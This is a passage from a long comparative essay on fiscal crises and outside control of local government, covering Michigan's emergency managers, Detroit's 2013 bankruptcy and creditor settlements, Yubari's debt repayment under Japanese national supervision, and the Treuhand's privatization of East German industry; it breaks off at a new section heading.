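Snyder has admitted that emergency management failed Flint but points to Detroit, whose finances are much stronger than before its manager took it into bankruptcy. Eric Scorsone, who wrote the 2013 fact sheet and later advised both cities, replies that Detroit's largest gains came from the bankruptcy court, which could reduce the city's debts. Scorsone at first thought the expanded law might be necessary but later changed his mind. He objects that managers make major decisions without holding open meetings or having to release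 records. He says the state treasury already has tools, such as audits and budget rules, that it could use without removing elected officials.

The case for managers is strongest where a council will not make cuts that it could, and much weaker in a city like Flint, where the tax base had collapsed and much of the remaining savings had to come from basic services such as water. The task force recommended that managers get expert support on health and safety, and that the state consider an ombudsman or a way to appeal against their decisions, but it did not ask for the manager law to be repealed.

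The law was still in force in April 2026, although no city or school district had a manager, according to Michigan Public's *Bill would repeal Michigan's emergency manager law* (2026). Governor Gretchen Whitmer, a Democrat who took office in 2019, opposes using managers, and her office has said the lack of them shows that her policies have improved local finances. But a later governor could still appoint them. Democrats proposed repeal in 2023 and again in the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4005* (2025). On 23 April 2026, nine Democratic senators introduced the Michigan Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 929* (2026), which would also repeal the law, and the Senate referred it to a committee. The office of Flint's mayor called for its immediate passage.

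## Detroit: bankruptcy and the choice of which neighbourhoods to serve

Detroit, like Flint, had an emergency manager. On 18 July 2013 the manager, a corporate lawyer named Kevyn Orr, filed for bankruptcy, making Detroit the largest American city to do so. In bankruptcy, a federal court could force lenders and pensioners to accept less than the city owed them, which no manager could do alone. The city also had to decide how to serve its 139 square miles after its population had fallen from 1.85 million in 1950 to about 685,000 by 2012.

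### Services and debts before the filing

About 40% of Detroit's 88,000 street lights did not work in April 2013, according to the City of Detroit's *Proposal for Creditors* (2013). Police took an average of 58 minutes to reach the most urgent calls, against a national average of 11. Detroit's average had been 30 minutes a year earlier, so a change in how the police recorded calls may explain part of the rise. Often only 10 to 14 of the city's 36 ambulances were running. The city had closed 210 of its 317 parks in a single year, and it had 78,000 abandoned buildings. The city wrote the proposal to persuade creditors to take losses, so it had reason to stress the worst figures. But Kinzey's *Restoring Detroit's Street Lighting System* (2015), a report for the US Department of Energy, put the share of broken street lights higher, at more than half.

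Detroit could not raise much more in taxes. Its rates were already at the legal maximum, and its residents had the heaviest tax burden per head in Michigan. Annual state aid had fallen by $161 million since 2002, more than the $135 million the city's property tax raised in 2012–13.

In a sworn statement, *Declaration of Kevyn D. Orr* (2013), Orr put the city's obligations at more than $18 billion. About $6.4 billion had specific revenue behind it, mostly water and sewer bills. The other $11.9 billion was unsecured:

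- $5.7 billion for retired workers' health insurance
- $3.5 billion for the shortfall in the pension funds
- $1.4 billion of "certificates of participation", which the city had sold in 2005 and 2006 to put money into the pension funds
- about $1 billion in ordinary bonds and other debts
- $0.3 billion owed to banks on contracts that had fixed the interest rate on the certificates, and which became very expensive when rates fell.

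Old obligations already took 38 cents of every dollar the city collected, and Orr expected them to take 65 cents within five years. A 10% fall in revenue cuts the money left for services by 16% when obligations take 38 cents of each dollar, and by 29% when they take 65 cents.

Retirees disputed the $3.5 billion pension shortfall that Orr's advisers had calculated. In their 2011 valuation, the funds had estimated the shortfall at $644 million. The advisers' figure was higher mainly because they assumed that the funds would earn less on their investments. The parties later settled on $3.1 billion.

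### The powers of the manager and the judge

Like Flint's managers, Orr held the powers of the mayor and council. Detroiters had voted 82% to 18% against the manager law in 2012, according to The Nation's *Bankrupting Democracy in Detroit*. The article also pointed out that the winner of the 2013 mayoral election would be unable to govern. The winner, Mike Duggan, gradually took over daily services, but Orr kept control of the city's finances and the bankruptcy.

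The judge, Steven Rhodes, could approve or reject the city's plan for its debts, but he could not write one, raise taxes or order the city to sell property. Creditors voted on the plan in groups, and he could impose it on a group that voted no if he found it fair. He had ruled that federal bankruptcy law allowed the city to cut pensions, although Michigan's constitution protects them.

Pensioners therefore had a vote on the plan, but other residents did not unless the city owed them money. In *Toward a People's Plan*, activists at the Boggs Center complained that Orr had produced more than 400 pages "written by lawyers, for lawyers", with no version the public could follow.

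### How the losses fell

In June 2013 Orr proposed spending $1.25 billion over ten years on public safety and clearing blight, and telling retirees to rely on the federal health-care law for insurance, according to InvestmentNews' *Detroit rocked city after debt default*. By November 2014 nearly every group of creditors had settled, some on far better terms than others. The table uses the figures in Rhodes's *Oral Opinion on the Record* (2014), which also estimates how several groups would have done if they had kept fighting in court.

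| Creditors | Their chance in court | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of bonds backed by a dedicated property tax | Even | 74% |
| Pensioners | 25% | 59–60% |
| Holders of bonds without a dedicated tax | 25% | 41% |
| People and firms owed less than $25,000 | No estimate | 25% |
| Insurers of the pension certificates | No estimate | 13%, plus rights to city property |
| Other unsecured creditors | No estimate | 13% |
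| Retirees, for health insurance | Very low | 10% |

The two banks with the interest-rate contracts, UBS and Bank of America, settled for $85 million, or about 29% of what the contracts were worth in June 2013. Rhodes had refused to approve an earlier deal that was more generous to the banks.

Retired police officers and firefighters kept their full basic pensions but lost 45% of their future cost-of-living increases. Other city retirees lost 4.5% of their pensions and all future increases. The lost increases will matter more over time. A retired clerk's $20,000 pension would drop to $19,100 at once, and after 20 years of 2% inflation it would buy what $12,900 bought at the start. Some retirees also had to repay interest that the pension fund had credited to their savings accounts when its investments were doing badly, though the plan capped their total loss at 20% of their yearly pension.

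The 60% in the table overstates how well retirees were protected. They also had a $4.3 billion claim for health insurance, of which the city paid 10%. Retirees recovered about 31% of what the city owed them for pensions and health insurance combined. The loss on health insurance alone, nearly $3.9 billion, was more than half of the $7 billion of debt that WTOP (2014) reports the plan erased. Even 31% may be too high, because the city later argued that the pension recoveries were well below 60%.

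### The grand bargain

The city owned the collection of the Detroit Institute of Arts, and some creditors wanted to sell it. Federal judges acting as mediators used the art to raise money for the pensions instead. Foundations promised $366 million over 20 years, and the museum promised to raise another $100 million. In return, the city gave the art to a charitable trust, which would keep it permanently in Detroit. The state agreed to pay $194.8 million at once instead of $350 million over 20 years. The parties called this the grand bargain and valued it at $816 million, counting the state's share as $350 million.

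The money went only to the pension funds, and the deal depended on the pensioners' votes. Retirees expected much deeper cuts if they refused. Of those who voted, 82% of the police and firefighters and 73% of the other retirees accepted. Rhodes said the result "borders on the miraculous" but acknowledged that some retirees would face severe hardship.

The state was also protecting itself. Pensioners gave up the right to sue it for failing to uphold the constitution's promise on pensions. If they had sued and won, the state might have owed Detroit's $3 billion shortfall and perhaps that of every other city in Michigan. Rhodes thought the state's payment was reasonable but "perhaps at the lowest end of the range".

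### Why some creditors did better

The strength of creditors' legal claims explains much of the difference in what they recovered. Bondholders with a plausible claim to part of the property tax got 74%, because losing that case would have cost the city money it needed for services. Retirees had almost no legal claim to health insurance and got 10%. But pensioners did much better than holders of ordinary bonds, although Rhodes judged that both groups had the same chance of winning. The pensioners benefited from the grand bargain, and the city also had a reason to treat them well because it still needed the loyalty of its current workers. Rhodes accepted that need as a fair reason to favour them.

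Orr's deadline also helped creditors who could delay the case. The council could remove him after 18 months, so he told the court he wanted to finish by September 2014. The limit gave elected officials some power over him, but it also made him keen to settle. Syncora, an insurer of the certificates, had several appeals under way. Besides its 13%, it got options to develop city land, a chance to run a downtown car park for 30 years and a longer lease on the road tunnel to Canada. Another insurer, FGIC, got the right to redevelop the site of a sports arena. The official percentages leave out most of the value of these rights.

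Delay was risky for the creditors as well. A lawyer for the city, quoted in IFLR's *Detroit reaches historic plan of adjustment*, thought the bondholders settled because they expected to lose before Judge Rhodes and did not want to risk appeals. Creditors with neither a special legal claim nor something the city wanted were in the weakest position. Unsecured creditors outside the main groups rejected the plan by 97 votes to 93, and those with small claims rejected it by 189 to 153, but Rhodes imposed it on both groups.

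### Which neighbourhoods to serve

In 2010 Mayor Dave Bing started work on a plan for the city's empty land. Planners published the resulting framework, *Detroit Future City*, in 2013, a few months before the bankruptcy. It divided residential Detroit into zones by how much housing and land was vacant and how strong the local property market was. The high-vacancy zones covered about 17% of the city's land, and 30% of their homes stood empty, compared with 16% in the low-vacancy zones.

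The planners proposed that the city renew pipes, roads and lights in the stronger areas. In the emptiest ones, it would maintain these systems for the remaining residents, but eventually replace them with smaller ones or shut them down, and turn much of the land into woods, ponds and farms. This resembles County Durham's category D and New York's planned shrinkage, but the framework promised to serve residents "where they live and work right now" and included no programme of compulsory moves. Still, people have a strong reason to leave a street that will never get new pipes or neighbours.

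The council never made the framework binding, so no official map marked the streets the city had given up on. But the city did choose between neighbourhoods when it spent new money. The Strategic Neighborhood Fund, which Duggan's administration set up with foundations and banks, began with three areas and later covered ten. The city also chose where to demolish. At about $8,500 a house, clearing all 78,000 abandoned buildings would have cost roughly $660 million. The city drew more than $250 million from the Hardest Hit Fund, which Congress had funded to help homeowners avoid foreclosure, and spent it in designated areas, mostly where enough people remained that removing a few ruins could save the rest of the block. It had demolished around 20,000 houses by 2020, when voters approved a further $250 million of borrowing to deal with many of those left.

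### Fewer street lights

The city handled street lighting differently. Orr's administration set up a Public Lighting Authority, which could borrow although the city was bankrupt. Thieves had stolen copper wire from the decrepit old system, and about 20,000 lights were on circuits where one failure put out the whole line. Michigan Public reported in 2014 that the city paid $28 million a year for all 88,000 lights, whether or not they worked.

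The authority first planned to install about 50,000 lights and raised this to 65,000 when it could borrow more. It placed them mostly by block length rather than by neighbourhood. Each corner got a light, and the City of Detroit's construction guide promised at least two more in the middle of any block longer than 700 feet. The authority removed the lights in alleys and many of those between corners, including some that worked. The new lamps were brighter, but the distance between them on residential streets could reach 350 feet. Kinzey calculated that the brightest spots on such a block would get more than 100 times as much light as the darkest, while the recommended limit was ten times.

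The U.S. Department of Energy reports that Detroit's Public Lighting Authority finished the new streetlights in December 2016, a year early, helped by a $185 million bond. This was a great improvement, as half the old lights had been out. But by 2019 about 25,000 of the new lights were failing early, according to Michigan Public's *Crews have begun replacing 25,000 defective Detroit streetlights* (2019). Residents also complained for years about dark stretches. The City of Detroit's *Mayor Sheffield, Public Lighting Authority announce plan to restore Mid-Block Lighting* (2026) reports that in 2026 the newly elected mayor, Mary Sheffield, ordered at least 3,000 extra lights for the middle of blocks. Roger Starr had warned New York against this kind of "thinning out", but in Detroit it left every neighbourhood with some light, and voters could later press for more.

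### The water shutoffs

In March 2014, while Orr was in charge, the city's water department announced that it would disconnect up to 3,000 customers a week who owed more than $150 or were two months behind. The department was under pressure to collect. In 2011–12, debt payments had taken about 86% of the water system's earnings after running costs, and 88% of the sewer system's. Holders of the water and sewer bonds kept almost everything they were owed.

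Residents' groups appealed to the United Nations. In June three of its independent experts, on water, housing and extreme poverty, replied that disconnecting people who could not afford to pay violated their human right to water. The department paused the shutoffs for about a month that summer, and Orr handed control of the department to Duggan, who offered new payment plans. Two of the experts visited in October and reported that at least 27,000 households had lost water service that year.

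The city argued that when some customers did not pay, their neighbours, many of them also poor, had to pay more. That is true of a system with high fixed costs, but it supports collecting from people who can pay, and the department had no reliable way to identify them. The experts' statements had no legal force in the United States. In September Rhodes refused to stop the shutoffs, finding no enforceable right to affordable water and warning that a ban would encourage people not to pay. Residents who lost their water had less protection in the bankruptcy than the investors who had lent to the water system.

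### Taxes on value that had gone

Michigan's constitution caps the taxable value of a home at half its market price. Detroit's house prices collapsed after 2007, but the city did not keep its valuations up to date. Orr admitted in his proposal to creditors that the valuations were "likely overstated" and that each employee in the assessor's office had about 15,000 properties to value, when the state recommended 4,000.

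Detroit's property tax was about $67 per $1,000 of taxable value, which was generally half of a house's market value. The owner of a $20,000 house should therefore have paid about $670 a year, but if the city still valued the house at $60,000, the bill was about $2,010. Many owners could not pay, and after three years of unpaid tax the county could take the house and auction it. Between 2011 and 2015 the county foreclosed on about a quarter of all the properties in Detroit.

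Each year from 2009 to 2015, Detroit over-assessed more than half of the city's homes, and the cheapest homes by the most. Many owners were poor enough to qualify for an exemption from property tax but never received one. In *Plundered* (2025), the law professor Bernadette Atuahene calls this predatory governance, in which public bodies raise money through policies that take wealth from Black homeowners.

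In an earlier study, Atuahene and Christopher Berry estimated that over-assessment caused about a tenth of the foreclosures, and about a quarter of those among the cheapest homes. Job losses, high tax rates and landlords who abandoned their properties caused many of the others. Even so, thousands of families probably lost homes over bills that were partly illegal. Over-assessment began under elected mayors and continued under Orr, and the city did not finish revaluing its homes until 2017. The county sold many of the foreclosed houses to speculators or passed them to public bodies, and some were added to the demolition list.

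### The recovery and its causes

Detroit left bankruptcy in December 2014 with about $1.7 billion to spend on services and demolition over ten years. The state created a Financial Review Commission to approve the city's budgets, union agreements and larger contracts, much as New York's control board had done. The commission stopped using most of these powers in 2018. In March 2024 the rating agency Moody's restored the investment-grade rating that the city had lost in 2009. *After 13+ years, Detroit's bankruptcy case is closed* (Staes, 2026) reports that a judge closed the case in May 2026 and that the city is making its required pension payments.

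Detroit has also stopped shrinking. Census estimates in May 2026 showed a third straight yearly gain, to nearly 650,000 people (Howard, *Detroit Grows Again*, 2026). That is still about 35,000 fewer than when Orr arrived. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of white residents rose 14% to about 69,000, while the number of Black residents fell 3% to about 479,000 (Census Dots, *Detroit, MI Demographics*). These are survey estimates, and the city has long argued that the Census Bureau undercounts it, though it lost its latest court challenge (Klinefelter, *Data expert argues U.S. Census Bureau must change its methods for Detroit*, 2026). University of Michigan forecasters expect further growth over the next five years but warn that the wage gap may persist (Klinefelter, *Study finds Detroit's workforce population outpaces the rest of Michigan*, 2026).

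The strongest argument for outside control is based on Detroit's debt. Elected officials had cut the city's workforce by more than a fifth since 2010 and agreed to state supervision in 2012, and Detroit still nearly ran out of cash. They could not have made thousands of creditors accept losses one by one. But the bankruptcy court imposed those losses, as Scorsone points out, and an American city can file for bankruptcy without an emergency manager. Stockton, California, did so in 2012 under its elected council and left bankruptcy without cutting its pensions. Its case took over two years, compared with 16 months for Detroit's, so the manager may have saved time. Stockton was also much smaller and had not lost its main industry, so the comparison doesn't show what an elected Detroit government would have achieved.

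Detroit also had help that had little to do with who governed it. The plan spared the city most of its pension payments for about a decade, and Staes counts the year beginning July 2026 as only the fourth in a row of full payments. The foundations and the federal government sent hundreds of millions of dollars. Private investors had begun buying downtown buildings before Orr arrived. Large cities across the country also regained people after the pandemic, according to Brookings' *Big city growth is slowing, reversing a post-pandemic resurgence*, so part of Detroit's growth would probably have come anyway. That growth began more than eight years after the city's elected government returned to power. Flint had emergency managers for longer than Detroit, but it had no bankruptcy or grand bargain and has not had a comparable recovery.

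## Yubari: a Japanese coal town under national supervision

Yubari, a former coal town in the mountains of Hokkaido in northern Japan, ran out of money in 2006 and has had to repay its lenders in full, whereas Detroit's creditors lost about $7 billion in its bankruptcy. About 116,000 people lived in Yubari in 1960. By 2025 there were 6,107, and 54% of them were 65 or older, according to opengov-jp's *Yubari (夕張市)*. Residents still elect a mayor and council, but since 2007 the city has worked under a financial plan that it cannot change without a national minister's consent.

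### From coal to tourism

In 1981 a gas leak killed 93 people at the Yubari New Mine. The mining company went bankrupt the next year and could not pay its workers, so the city bought its land and the miners' housing for about 2.6 billion yen and took over its hospital. The last mine closed in 1990. Tsujimichi, a researcher at a Hokkaido institute, puts the cost of dealing with the closures at 58.3 billion yen between 1979 and 1994, of which the city borrowed 33.2 billion, in a history of the city's financial collapse (*夕張市の財政破綻の軌跡と再建の課題*, 2010).

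Tetsuji Nakata, mayor from 1979 to 2003, tried to replace coal with tourism. A company part-owned by the city opened a coal museum, an amusement park and a hotel. In 1990 the home affairs minister gave Yubari an award for its lively development. Around 1991 an official in the same ministry told another struggling town that Yubari would probably need a financial rescue too.

The city kept buying tourist facilities as private investors left. In 2002 a developer pulled out of its hotel and ski resort, which residents and local businesses pressed the city to save. Yubari could not get approval to issue bonds for the hotel, so the developer's main bank, Mizuho, lent the money to a land corporation, and the city promised to cover the repayments. The bank in effect moved a bad loan from the failing developer to the city.

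### How the debt stayed hidden

Yubari hid its losses with short-term loans. Japanese cities have separate accounts for activities such as tourism, and they may count money received in April and May towards the financial year that ended in March. Suppose the tourism account loses 1 billion yen a year. In the first year the city's general account borrows 1 billion from a bank and lends it to the tourism account. The next spring the city borrows 2 billion and lends that to the tourism account, which uses it to pay back the first loan and cover the new year's loss. The city repays the bank, and because the tourism account's repayment counts towards the old year, that year's books balance. After ten years the city is borrowing 10 billion and has never reported a deficit.

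The city had done this since 1992. Hokkaido's government tolerated the practice because the loans were formally repaid on time. It condemned the practice only after the Hokkaido Shimbun newspaper revealed the size of the debt in June 2006. Once the city had closed its tourism and hospital accounts, the deficit came to 35.3 billion yen, about $300 million at the time. Tourism accounted for just over half of it.

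Scholars disagree about who was to blame. *夕張市における公営事業と国保事業の現状と課題について* (Hashimoto and Kimura, 2015) cites one book that stresses the responsibility of the national and Hokkaido governments and another that holds the city more responsible. The city chose to buy the hotels and disguise the losses. But the mine closures had already left it with heavy debts, the national government was cutting its grants, and officials above it had known for years that it was in trouble.

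### What the minister controls

Yubari first proposed to repay about 1 billion yen a year for 36 years. The internal affairs ministry considered this too long, and the plan the minister approved in March 2007 allowed 18 years. Hokkaido lent the city enough at low interest to repay its banks in full.

In 2010 Yubari moved to a new plan under a stricter national law. The city converted its remaining deficit of 32.2 billion yen into a special bond, which it must repay by March 2027. The mayor must base each budget on the plan. To change the plan, the city needs the council's approval and then the minister's consent, which it requests through the governor of Hokkaido.

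Even small changes go through this procedure. The internal affairs ministry's *夕張市財政再生計画の変更（令和８年７月）の概要* (2026) lists an extra 9 million yen to extend a discount on water bills and an extra 1 million yen (a few thousand dollars) because the price of a replacement bus had risen. The city changed its plan five times in the financial year that ended in March 2026. It also needs the minister's permission to borrow. The ministry's *令和７年度夕張市の地方債許可（第２次分）について* (2026) describes one application to borrow 3.3 million yen for sewers.

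As under New York's control board, elected officials still propose the budget and run the services, but Yubari's minister also approves individual items.

### What the city cut

The 2007 plan limited the city to the minimum services that residents needed. *夕張市政の体制転換と公共サービス編制の変容（中)* (Mitsumoto and Kanai 2010) examines this standard. City workers took the heaviest losses. Basic pay fell by 30% and bonuses by 60%, cutting average yearly earnings by 40% to almost 50%. The city also planned to cut retirement payments from 57 months' salary to 20 over five years. For many workers, leaving at once paid more than staying for five years, and 152 left in March 2007. The city hall staff fell from 260 to 126, and the number of managers from 57 to 15.

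The planners based Yubari's staffing target on Satosho, a commuter town in western Japan with a similar population. Yubari covers 763 square kilometres, much of it under heavy snow in winter, while Satosho covers 12. Yubari could keep basic services going only because Hokkaido and other local governments lent it staff.

The city closed its library and nine swimming pools. It merged three middle schools into one in 2010 and scheduled its seven primary schools to merge a year later. The council had already cut its seats from 18 to nine.

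The city also raised its property tax from the standard 1.4% to 1.45%, set residents' income tax above the standard rate and added 150 to 200 yen to the price of official certificates. But the town was small and ageing and had little left to tax. The higher tax rates have brought in only 589 million yen, compared with 47.9 billion yen in spending cuts, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *夕張市の将来負担比率45.0％、計画の139.5％を下回る* (2026).

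In 2025–26 national grants supplied 5.5 billion yen of Yubari's 10.1 billion yen of revenue, and local taxes supplied 0.9 billion. The payment on the special bond was 2.6 billion, almost three times what the city collected in tax, so in practice the national government funded much of the repayment. It and Hokkaido also covered most of the interest. The grants kept the town running, but a large share of its budget went on old debts. The yearly payment came to about 230,000 yen for each of the 11,000 residents in 2010 and about 420,000 yen for each resident in 2025.

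### Protest, bargaining and the limits of both

At meetings about the first plan in 2006, residents shouted at officials, and television coverage became sympathetic. Local elections were due across Japan the next spring. In late December the internal affairs minister, Yoshihide Suga, visited Yubari and promised to show consideration for children and the elderly. The city then restored cheap bus travel for older people, kept some facilities open and postponed the school mergers. The mayor did not run again, and Hajime Fujikura won the April election by 3,330 votes to 2,988.

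In 2009 Fujikura sought much better terms, proposing that Yubari repay 7.9 billion yen over ten years and that Hokkaido and the national government help with the other 24.4 billion. The Democratic Party had just taken power nationally, and one of its deputy ministers had encouraged him. But ministry officials feared that cancelling debt would set a bad example, and other towns in Hokkaido asked why Yubari deserved special treatment. The final plan left the debt in place but included 74 projects that residents needed, such as better housing, and Hokkaido and the national government promised help worth roughly 10 billion yen.

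Race and party politics complicate any explanation of the Michigan takeovers. Yubari's residents were not a racial minority, and the main terms stayed in place when the governing party in Tokyo changed. Officials were harsh anyway, mainly because many other towns also depended on national grants and might have expected relief if Yubari had received it. Yubari shows that a government can impose severe cuts on a place without racial or partisan divisions when it wants to discourage others from borrowing, though race may still have mattered in Michigan.

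Tsujimichi thought the plan still put repayment before recovery and did too little to create jobs. He suggested abolishing the city and having Hokkaido provide its services directly until residents could establish a new one. Residents would have lost their local vote in exchange for relief from a debt the town could hardly repay.

### Moving people closer together

Yubari began as a string of mining settlements, and much of its public housing ended up scattered and half empty. The 2010 plan included money to move tenants into fewer buildings. Because of the city's debt, Hokkaido pressed it to keep both construction and demolition to a minimum, which slowed a move that might have reduced its running costs. A Bloomberg article quoted on the blog rfmcdonald later described the town's efforts to shrink to fit its population, then about 9,000.

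The reasoning is the same as in County Durham, but Yubari had bought the miners' housing in 1982. It was therefore the landlord of many of the people it wanted to move and could offer them another home in the same town. Withdrawing from a settlement still leaves people who would rather stay worse off. Yubari concentrated services in the same way, for example by planning a single primary school in the Shimizusawa district.

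National rules also discouraged concentration. The city considered moving its ageing clinic to the area where most people lived, but Hashimoto and Kimura point out that the clinic would then lose its remote-area status.

### Did closing the hospital do no harm?

In 2007 a medical corporation took over the 171-bed municipal hospital and ran it as a 19-bed clinic, and it stopped being an emergency hospital. Its doctors, led by Tomohiko Murakami, turned to prevention and home visits. They promoted pneumonia vaccination and dental care, and treated long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes.

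Many people have since cited Yubari as proof that a town can lose its hospital without harm to health. *夕張市の医療崩壊は、市民生活へどう影響したか？* (2016), an outside contributor's article published by Nomura Securities, reports that medical spending fell and that the age-adjusted death rate did not change, although the number of people over 75 kept growing. Uehara's *超高齢社会と多職種連携型医療* presents Yubari as a model for an ageing Japan and includes a chart of the same death rate. A graduate of the dental school where Uehara teaches chaired the clinic's operator, so the article is not disinterested.

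Both use the standardized mortality ratio, which is the number of deaths in a town divided by the number it would have if people of each age died at the national rate, multiplied by 100. The ratio adjusts for the ages of Yubari's residents but not for the health of the people who left.

A hypothetical town shows how much this could matter. It has 3,000 older people, and 5% of them die each year, the same as nationally, so its ratio is 100. Of these people, 100 are very frail, and 20 of those would die in a normal year. The hospital closes, and everyone's risk of dying rises by a tenth. If nobody moves, deaths rise from 150 to 165 and the ratio rises to 110. If the 100 frail people move to a city with a hospital, their deaths are counted there. Among the other 2,900, 143 die, compared with 145 expected at the national rate, so the town's ratio is 99 and the closure seems to have done no harm.

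Departures could also distort the figures the other way, if the healthiest older people moved to live near their children. The ratio alone doesn't show which effect was larger. In a town with about 150 deaths a year, the ratio can also easily vary by 15% from one year to the next by chance.

The fall in medical spending has the same weakness, since patients who need expensive treatment have the most reason to leave. The fall also may not have lasted for everyone. Hashimoto and Kimura found that in the city's own health insurance scheme, which mainly covers people under 75, residents had seen doctors more often and cost more per person since 2010.

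In *自治体病院の閉鎖・縮小が地域医療や地域社会に与える影響の検証*, Ando designed a stronger test for Choshi, a city east of Tokyo whose hospital of nearly 400 beds closed in 2008. The study compares areas at different distances from the hospital before and after the closure, and tracks patient numbers at nearby hospitals and the population of each age group. A similar study of Yubari would need to trace the people who moved away.

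The evidence makes a large rise in deaths among those who stayed unlikely. But they still had a clinic, home visits and an active prevention programme, so Yubari can show at most that good primary care replaced much of what a failing hospital had done. It provides little evidence about towns that close a hospital and put nothing in its place.

### After the debt

In March 2026 Yubari still owed 2.5 billion yen on the special bond, out of total general borrowing of 14.1 billion, and had 7.2 billion in reserves. It expects to pay off the bond by March 2027. Supervision will continue until March 2030, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *夕張市の再生振替特例債、今年度末に返済完了へ* (2026). One reason is that cities are assessed under the law on a three-year average of their debt payments, which will take time to fall.

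Mayor Tsukasa Atsuya said in June 2026 that staff pay would return to normal from April 2027 (*Bankruptcy-Induced Salary Cuts for Yubari City Workers to End*, 2026). Property tax should return to the standard rate at the same time, according to News On Japan's *Bankrupt Yubari City to Complete Debt Repayment Next Year* (2026).

The repayment plan has met its own goals, but the town has shrunk faster than its planners expected. In 2007 they forecast 7,298 residents at the end of the original plan, in 2024–25, but the 2024 register listed 6,411. Some of that loss would have happened anyway, because 41% of residents were over 65 in 2007. Higher taxes, fewer services and the loss of more than 100 city jobs probably led some younger people to leave.

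Paying off the bond will not free much money for services. The city's yearly debt payments should fall by 2.7 billion yen in 2027–28, but its total budget will fall by 3.2 billion, partly because it expects smaller national grants and lower tax revenue.

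## East Germany: mass redundancy with large transfers

East Germans lost their industry much faster than the people of Yubari did, and they received far more outside money, which they did not have to repay. The German Democratic Republic (GDR), a communist state of about 16 million people, opened its border in November 1989. It adopted West Germany's currency on 1 July 1990 and joined the Federal Republic of Germany on 3 October. In the first half of 1991, eastern industry produced about a third of what it had produced a year earlier. In 1991 the west sent net transfers worth 64% of the east's entire output.

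### Why the factories failed

Politicians agreed on a shared currency largely to stop people from leaving East Germany. Zank (2019), in *Insufficient data, short time spans, illusions and multiple pressures*, reconstructs the decision from the records of Chancellor Helmut Kohl's office. The GDR was nearly bankrupt. A 1989 report warned its leaders that they would have to cut living standards by 25 to 30% just to keep the foreign debt from growing. Many easterners were moving west, where up to 80% of people said they increasingly saw the newcomers as a burden. Wolfgang Schäuble, West Germany's interior minister, argued that only a quick monetary union could bring this migration under control.

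The hardest question was how many Deutschmarks (DM) workers should get for their eastern marks. In March 1990 the Bundesbank, West Germany's central bank, recommended one DM for two eastern marks. It warned that at one for one, most eastern companies could not survive international competition and unemployment might rise dramatically. The proposal set off protests in the east. Kohl's allies had just won the GDR's first free election by promising rapid unification, and the new eastern government would not accept less than one for one. On 1 May the leaders of Kohl's coalition agreed to convert wages and pensions at that rate. They converted debts and most savings at one for two, so state-owned firms still had to repay half the face value of their old debts in a much stronger currency.

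On average, eastern workers produced about a sixth as much as western ones, but after the conversion they earned about a third as much. Suppose a western worker makes 60 parts an hour for DM 30, so each part costs DM 0.50 in wages, and an eastern worker makes ten parts an hour for ten eastern marks. If the eastern wage is converted at one to one, each part costs DM 1, twice as much as in the west. At two eastern marks to one Deutschmark, each part costs DM 0.50, the same as in the west.

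At the Bundesbank's rate, the average eastern firm would have had the same labour cost per part as a western one, but its workers would have earned a sixth of western pay with an open border beside them. Zank treats the one-for-one rate as the essential problem, but the lower rate might have sent more people west, and wages would probably have risen quickly anyway. West German unions feared competition from cheap labour and opposed letting eastern firms agree on lower pay.

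The firms also lost customers, because eastern shoppers at first preferred western goods and buyers in the Soviet bloc did not have enough Deutschmarks to keep buying. *The Big Sell* (Mergele, Hennicke and Lubczyk, 2023) cites a study of 183 large enterprises, based on 1989 figures, which found that all but one spent more on making their goods than the goods were worth on the world market. Many of these firms would have failed at any plausible exchange rate.

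Employment in the east fell from 8.9 million in 1989 to 6.4 million in 1996. The fall was worst in industry, where Sinn (1995) put employment at about a fifth of its former level.

### The agency that sold the economy

In 1990 most of these workers had the same employer, the Treuhandanstalt ("trust agency", or Treuhand), which had taken over almost the whole economy that spring. It held 8,000 firms with 45,000 sites and four million employees, plus 20,000 restaurants and shops (Czada 1995). In June the GDR's parliament ordered the Treuhand to privatize as much as possible, as quickly as possible, and to close firms that could not compete. It was also supposed to preserve jobs.

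Consultants graded the larger firms from one (profitable) to six (beyond saving), and the Treuhand's board usually followed their advice. The agency split up the big conglomerates, which left it with nearly 12,900 firms. It sold about 7,400 of them, closed about 3,500 and handed most of the others to towns or former owners. It had lost DM 256 billion by the time it shut at the end of 1994, and the federal government absorbed the loss. On average, seven in ten employees lost their jobs, according to Orte der Einheit, a German website on the history of unification.

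The Treuhand answered to the federal finance ministry and to a supervisory board on which federal ministries, the new eastern state governments, business associations and trade unions had seats. The ministry could review decisions about the largest firms, but Mergele and colleagues found that it rarely did. *Reaktion der Bundesregierung auf die Feststellungen des Bundesrechnungshofes zur Rechts- und Fachaufsicht*, a 1993 parliamentary question by the opposition MP Schumann, quotes the federal audit office's finding that the ministry had not checked whether the agency obeyed its instructions. Malycha nevertheless argues in *Politische Kontrolle?* (2020) that the agency worked largely under the influence of the government's economic policy, while the government stayed in the background. Voters could remove those ultimately responsible only in a national election, in which westerners were the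 large majority.

No workforce or town could veto a closure. As late as 1994, a paper of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, called for better ways for employees to defend their interests in the firms that the Treuhand still held. Workers protested with marches and hunger strikes. The Red Army Faction, a West German terrorist group, probably murdered the agency's president, Detlev Rohwedder, in 1991.

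Protest had some effect. Mergele and colleagues summarize a study by Harald Hau, which found that the agency increasingly favoured large enterprises in its subsidies. Hau argues that this happened because closing plants became politically impossible in sectors that had already lost many jobs. Small firms had less of this protection.

Westerners bought most of the better firms; easterners had little capital and few contacts. ZEW's *Treuhand Sold Productive Firms Mainly to West German Buyers* reports that West German investors owned 51% of the firms in its sample by 1995, and that these firms had 68% of the jobs. Mergele and colleagues found that firms with western owners were more likely to survive for 20 years than locally owned ones, even allowing for their initial productivity. This is evidence against what many people suspected, that western companies were buying eastern rivals to shut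 them down.

German History in Documents and Images' *Closing the Treuhandanstalt* (1994) reports that buyers also pledged 1.5 million jobs, but the early contracts included no penalties for breaking these pledges. In 1992 Birgit Breuel, Rohwedder's successor, estimated that 20 to 30% of the promised jobs had never appeared.

In 1993 the federal government told MPs that the Treuhand had never pursued a policy of deindustrialization. Mergele and colleagues' results partly support this, since the agency chose which firms to keep about as well as a simple ranking by productivity would have. But the government also set the pace of privatization, and Ludwig (2020) argues that it badly underestimated the task of privatizing a whole economy in four years, when the world economy was weak and investors were hard to find. Mergele and colleagues compared only the choice of firms, so their results do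 not show whether a slower sale would have saved more firms.

### What the west paid for

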